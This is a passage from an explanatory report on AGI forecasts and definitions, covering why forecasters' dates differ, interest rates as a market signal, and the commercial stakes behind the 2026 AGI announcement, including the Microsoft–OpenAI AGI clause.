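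The surest way to keep standards from shifting is to fix them in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks. Marcus cannot alter the tasks now that some look achievable. ARC Prize likewise warned about perfect scores before any model had come near one.

### What the forecasts predict

Recent forecasts of AGI range from next year to the next century, but forecasters define AGI differently. In November 2026, Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines it roughly as a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. A month earlier, The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. His definition requires the full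 range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive Einstein's theory of general relativity.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) when a machine would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups answered on the assumption that such a machine will exist by the end of the century, so the median dates would be later if they also accounted for the chance that it will not.

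| Who made the forecast | What the machine must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | The mental tasks people can typically do | 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
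| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Fully automate human labour, which also requires employers to use the machines | Median 2116 |

Forecasts depend on how the target is defined. The last two rows come from a single survey, cited by Sarma and colleagues, in which changing the target moved the median by 69 years. They add that rewording the same question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Definitions can also explain the gap between Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts. Legg's definition is less demanding, so a machine should meet it first, and the two forecasts are consistent.

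The gap between Hassabis and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is about 20 years, and definitions explain much less of it. Hassabis's definition is, if anything, more demanding, since a machine with the full range of human abilities, good enough to rediscover general relativity, should also be able to outperform a very good accountant or translator. The word "every" in the panel's question may account for a few years, because a single occupation where machines lag can delay the milestone. Most of the gap must come from different beliefs about the facts, such as whether larger versions of present methods can solve the problems with learning and reliability.

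The dates of the forecasts probably matter too. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the gains on the ARC games and in freelance work that Legg and Hassabis had seen by the autumn. Expert opinion can also change fast. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. They also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A shared definition would therefore narrow the range of forecasts, but they would still differ by decades.

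Financial markets provide an indirect forecast of AGI. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed the economist Basil Halperin, who looks for signs of AGI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, these rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Annual growth of 10 percent would imply real rates near 10 percent. Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because technology companies are investing heavily, but Astra's launch barely changed them. Halperin concludes that investors do not expect an economic transformation soon. However, this is evidence about growth, and a machine could match a person's abilities for years before it had much effect on the economy.

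### Commercial interests and the Microsoft clause

The people who announced AGI in September had money at stake. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and that Huang, in his post announcing AGI, also said another 400,000 Nvidia processors would soon come online. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

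None of this makes the claim false, and sceptics have interests of their own. Marcus has a bet and his reputation as a critic of the technology at stake, and Forrester used its verdict on Astra to promote a report and advice for its clients. The announcement did little for Huang's company, Nvidia, in the short term. Roytburg notes that its shares fell by 2 percent when markets reopened after the weekend, while shares in CoreWeave, a data centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15 percent.

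For several years the term AGI also had legal force. Huxiu reports that when Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI insisted on a clause that would end Microsoft's rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to keep such an important technology from becoming one company's property, but the contract did not define AGI. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger based on profit, regardless of how capable the system was in other ways. It would end Microsoft's exclusive rights once OpenAI had a system able to generate profits of around $100 billion.

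In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and procedure had not changed, but two months later they removed the terms that depended on such a declaration. Microsoft's licence now lasts until 2032, and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

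When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. Huxiu draws no conclusion about the motives for changing the agreement, and companies have many reasons to replace a vague condition with fixed dates. Still, a formal declaration in March would have put Microsoft's rights at stake and sent the question to outside experts. In September the same words had neither effect, so they are weaker evidence that OpenAI believed Astra had met any particular standard.
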